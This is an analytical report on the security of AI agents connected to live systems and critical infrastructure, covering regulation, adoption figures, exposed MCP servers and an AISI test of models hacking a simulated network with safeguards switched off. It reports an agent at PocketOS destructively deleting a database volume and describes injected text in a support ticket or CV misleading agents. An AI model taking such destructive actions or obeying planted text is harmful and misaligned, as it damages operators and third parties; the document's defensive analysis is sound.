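The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only after CISA issues a final rule. In late September 2026 the act was expected to move forward soon, but Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported that key details were still uncertain. Until the rule takes effect, a private water company may have no general federal duty to tell CISA about a disruption to its systems, whether or not an AI agent caused it.

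A newer CIP standard, approved by the US energy regulator in 2025, requires grid operators to monitor traffic inside their protected networks as well as at the edge. The first compliance deadlines fall in 2028. Internal monitoring should make a misbehaving agent easier to notice, because the agent would typically already be inside the network.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in the management or operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself. The Act gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

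This covers much less than the phrase "AI in critical infrastructure" suggests. An agent that warns of dangerous chlorine levels would probably qualify, but one that answers questions about water bills would not. An agent that schedules repairs might not qualify either, although a postponed inspection can also lead to an accident.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the authorities must be notified within two days. A utility that turns a general-purpose agent into a safety component can legally become its supplier and take on all the supplier's duties.

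The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Operators should check the current amended text for the binding date and not rely on summaries of the 2024 version, which may be out of date. A delay would not affect the GDPR or NIS2, which already apply to the same operators.

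## Is deployment outrunning security practice?

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to keep agents on low-risk tasks, but report that agents already operate in critical infrastructure. Deployment is outrunning security practice if organisations are connecting agents to live systems faster than they are putting controls in place. Many technologies go through such a stage, so it also matters whether this gap does more harm than earlier ones did.

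### How fast connections are multiplying

Official statistics mostly measure AI use in general rather than the use of agents. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The figure includes speech recognition and image analysis, and it doesn't show how many businesses let AI act on a live database.

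In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 23% of nearly 2,000 respondents in 105 countries said their organisation was scaling up an agentic system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting. The 23% includes organisations scaling agents in only one part of the business, and no more than 10% of respondents reported scaling them in any given business function. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and people who answer such surveys are probably more interested in AI than people who don't. The figures are well over a year old, so the share may be much higher now.

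The strongest sign of growth is that MCP's development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, a fourfold rise this year. But downloads don't measure the number of connections. A project that rebuilds its software 50 times a day and fetches a fresh copy each time adds about 1,500 downloads a month without adding a user. Downloads can also understate use, because a company may install a connector once and let thousands of employees use it.

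The growth rate in downloads is more informative than the total if the number of downloads per real connection has stayed about the same. That ratio may have risen, since coding agents now start many builds themselves. Even so, a fourfold rise in downloads is hard to explain without many new connections. The number of connections that reach production systems is unknown.

### Whether controls are keeping up

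Surveys of agent security often come from companies that sell it, and the answers are hard to interpret. A manager can truthfully say that the company keeps an inventory of its agents even if that inventory is a spreadsheet nobody has updated in months. The riskiest agents may be ones the manager was never told about, which would be missing from both the spreadsheet and the survey.

A survey question about whether the company can shut off its agents has a similar weakness, because few people know whether they can revoke an agent's credentials everywhere until they have tried. A better question would be how long revocation took in the last drill.

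Direct measurements avoid this problem. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the MCP servers that outsiders can easily find accept requests from anyone, so a basic control is often missing. But scans can't show how many agents have excessive permissions or lack independent backups. The evidence on those controls comes mostly from individual incidents.

Soft deletes, peer review and separate development databases were already established practices, but Railway, Amazon and Replit introduced or extended them only after their incidents.

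These cases show that controls sometimes lag behind deployment, but not how often, because companies that had the controls in place would have had no incident to report.

### Why the controls come late

One cause is that suppliers choose defaults for quick setup. Blair Rampling of Percona told SecurityBrief UK that defaults are "optimised for developer velocity, not for security", and that many teams assume a managed service is secure as delivered. Suppliers have a commercial reason to keep setup quick, since a new user who has to configure a login before seeing any result may try a competitor instead. Rampling suggests automatic checks before launch that block a release if a setting is insecure, so that nobody has to remember to look for it.

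Teams can also deploy agents without review. A security team often learns about new software when someone requests a budget or an account, but a developer who gives an agent an existing token needs neither and can finish in an afternoon. Robert M. Lee's argument about pressure from boards and investors also applies here, because a review that delays a popular project is easy to shorten.

MCP's rules change often, which also gives developers a reason to wait for the standard to settle, but a server that is already public needs some kind of login in the meantime.

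Finally, much of the harm from a failure falls on people outside the company. When PocketOS lost its database, its customers had to deal with people who had come to collect cars. A patient whose records were accessible through an open DBHub server had probably never heard of DBHub. The company that connects the agent gets all of the time saved but bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to spend on controls. Breach-notification laws and lawsuits make it bear more of the damage, but usually only after the harm has happened.

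Underinvestment also predates AI agents. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses in the country's organisations that AI can now uncover and exploit.

### What happened with open databases and cloud storage

Many early installations of MongoDB, a popular database, accepted connections from any network without a password. In December 2015 a search on Shodan found about 35,000 open MongoDB servers. In January 2017 criminals began deleting data from such servers and leaving ransom notes, and within about a week they had hit more than 27,000. Other products had similar problems, and their makers eventually changed the defaults.

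| Product | Example of exposure | Changed default |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | More than 27,000 databases wiped in January 2017 | Since late 2017, new installations accept connections only from their own machine |
| Redis | About 39,000 reachable servers without a password in 2022 | Since 2016, refuses outside connections if the operator has set neither a password nor a network address |
| Elasticsearch | Many of the nearly 4,000 databases wiped in one series of attacks in July 2020 | Since 2022, requires a login |
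| Amazon S3 file storage | Details of 198 million US voters, left public by one contractor in 2017 | Since April 2023, blocks public access to all new storage areas |

A safer default works better than a warning in the documentation because it protects people who never think about the setting. It does less for old installations, and users can still switch it off. In 2022, six years after the change, Censys counted about 350,000 reachable Redis servers, and about 11% of them still had no password.

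That is well below the share for MCP servers, as one would expect from a safer default. But the two groups of servers differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the default. Amazon's case also differs slightly because its storage was already private unless a customer opened it, and the newer setting mainly makes it harder to open by mistake.

### A familiar problem with a familiar remedy

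A sceptic can fairly say that open connectors repeat the mistake of open databases on a smaller scale. Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 MCP servers without a login, about a tenth of the number of open MongoDB servers in 2015, and most of those they sampled were tests or demonstrations. None of the incidents described above caused nearly as much damage as those of January 2017. The known remedies for open databases should also work for connectors, because both expose data to strangers in the same way.

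The comparison does not hold for attacks that work through the agent itself. Requiring a login stopped strangers from deleting MongoDB databases. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent had a valid login and a customer's ticket still misled it, so no change to the default network settings would have helped.

Agents also act quickly. An ordinary script can delete a database just as fast, but a person writes it beforehand and a colleague can review it. The agent at PocketOS chose to delete the volume while it was working, so there was no script to review.

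An agent may also combine permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading personnel files and sending email. A sentence in a CV might then lead the agent to email those files to an applicant. Many employees have both permissions, and criminals trick employees through phishing, but a company can train its staff and discipline anyone who is careless, and a sentence in a CV would rarely persuade a recruiter to send the files.

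The sceptics are right so far about recorded harm, and right that authentication is the remedy for connectors that strangers can reach. They are too optimistic if they expect authentication to deal with misled or mistaken agents, which also need narrow permissions.

### Attackers with agents of their own

Attackers now use agents too, which makes familiar security mistakes more dangerous. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, describes software that uses language-model agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. According to CISA, this software lets attackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more ways into each, but they still use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities.

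Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA didn't report any break-ins through an AI agent's connector, and an attack on an infrastructure company may reach only its office network. The alert is therefore good evidence that the threat has grown, but not that connected agents are being attacked.

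Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) dates that statement to 24 November.

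Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The two statements may be about different things, because an AI-assisted attacker can log in with a stolen password without exploiting a new vulnerability. Investigators may also have needed time to recognise which attacks involved AI. The word "marked" doesn't specify the size of the rise.

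#### Why speed and scale are enough

Many neglected systems used to survive because nobody examined them. The NCSC warns that a forgotten key or unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

If there were 5,000 neglected connectors on the internet and a skilled person needed half an hour to examine each, checking them all would take that person 2,500 hours, or more than a year of work. A hundred agents that each needed five minutes per connector would finish in just over four hours, so attackers would have no reason to skip the small or obscure ones.

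Agents have already found stray credentials. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that the models that reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026 mostly used basic means, including exposed credentials. The PocketOS agent found its token in much the same way, although nobody had asked it to attack anything.

For now, the attack software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter. CISA advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. An attack may be harder to spot in a company that uses many agents of its own, because they can also make hundreds of requests in a few minutes. Giving each agent a separate identity would help the security team tell the company's agents from an intruder's.

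Someone also has to respond to alerts. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos said that someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. may have to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, said that such a utility may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody watching overnight. Both want the federal government to help fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Security vendors might gain from that spending, but a utility that can't afford overnight staff has few other options.

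### The Zero Energy test

CISA's statement that attackers have no new techniques describes the tools it has seen so far, and may not hold for more capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

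AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The project took five months. In AISI's earlier tests, the designers had planted a weak route for the model to find, but this network had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
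|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its simulated networks before.

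The conditions of the test matter a good deal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The results do not describe the models as the public uses them.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.
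- The network was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users. That left fewer ways in, but also less to search.
- The models had no internet access.

Zero Energy also simulated an office network, so the test doesn't show that a model could take control of a pump or a turbine.

The lack of defenders may be the most important condition. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the network attack simulations but in only 52% of tasks that required it to avoid detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 51% of those tasks. On that evidence, the newer model is better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, so a team that watches its network still has a reasonable chance of catching it.

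Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against "fully hardened targets", but the same model beat Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a more secure network, in every run it finished. The two evaluators may have had different standards for a hardened target, or the accidental foothold may have made AISI's test easier. AISI plans to separate these possibilities in the next version by testing one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

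The setup error makes the result more relevant to companies with badly protected connectors, because an intruder who takes over such a connector may also start with some access to internal systems. The test suggests that a capable model could use that limited access to take control of a whole office network, at least if nobody is monitoring it. If criminals get a comparable model without safeguards, the median cost of $168 means that a company can't rely on being too small to be worth attacking.

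### The case for connecting anyway

Keeping agents away from live data also has drawbacks. CISA says that organisations deploy agents to automate operations and improve efficiency, according to MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption*. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency is committed to supporting the adoption of secure AI, as quoted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. Neither statement measures productivity. Agents' share of queries on Honeycomb's service also only suggests a benefit, because people often use a tool before anyone has checked whether it saves time.

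Still, agents are clearly useful for some jobs. An agent that can read a retailer's order database could answer a manager's question in a minute, rather than the question waiting days for an analyst. This job needs only read access to a few tables, so the company can get most of the benefit while avoiding most of the risk.

#### Faster defence

Defenders also use AI. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI lets software makers find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The developers of Linux, which runs on many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. This is a strong argument for using AI in security, but a weaker one for connecting agents to production, because much of the work needs only the source code and a test machine.

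To investigate an intrusion, an agent needs permission to read the relevant logs. To stop the intruder, it may also need permission to disconnect a machine or suspend an account. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can still do much to make use of agents.

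Defenders have more to lose than attackers when their agents make mistakes. An attacker whose agent accidentally crashes a server can move on to the next target, but a hospital whose agent disconnects the wrong server has caused its own outage. Defenders can reduce this risk by letting an agent read logs and recommend responses, but carry out only those that staff can quickly reverse. An agent that watches for intruders is also a poor substitute for closing an open port, and Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, warns against adding defensive AI to "a broken foundation".

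#### Use that nobody can see

A ban on agents may hide their use without stopping it. A developer who finds an agent useful can run it on a laptop with a personal subscription and an old database password. The company then has no log of what the agent did and no separate identity to revoke, and staff may hesitate to report a mistake because that would mean admitting they broke the ban. This is plausible because Supabase had to build safeguards for customers who connect agents to production data against its advice.

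This is a good objection to a ban that isn't enforced. A company can enforce a ban much better by keeping production passwords off developers' laptops, where an agent could find and use them. It can also offer an approved connector with read-only access to the tables people most often need. Some staff will still ask for more access, and the security team can learn from those requests which jobs people want agents to do.
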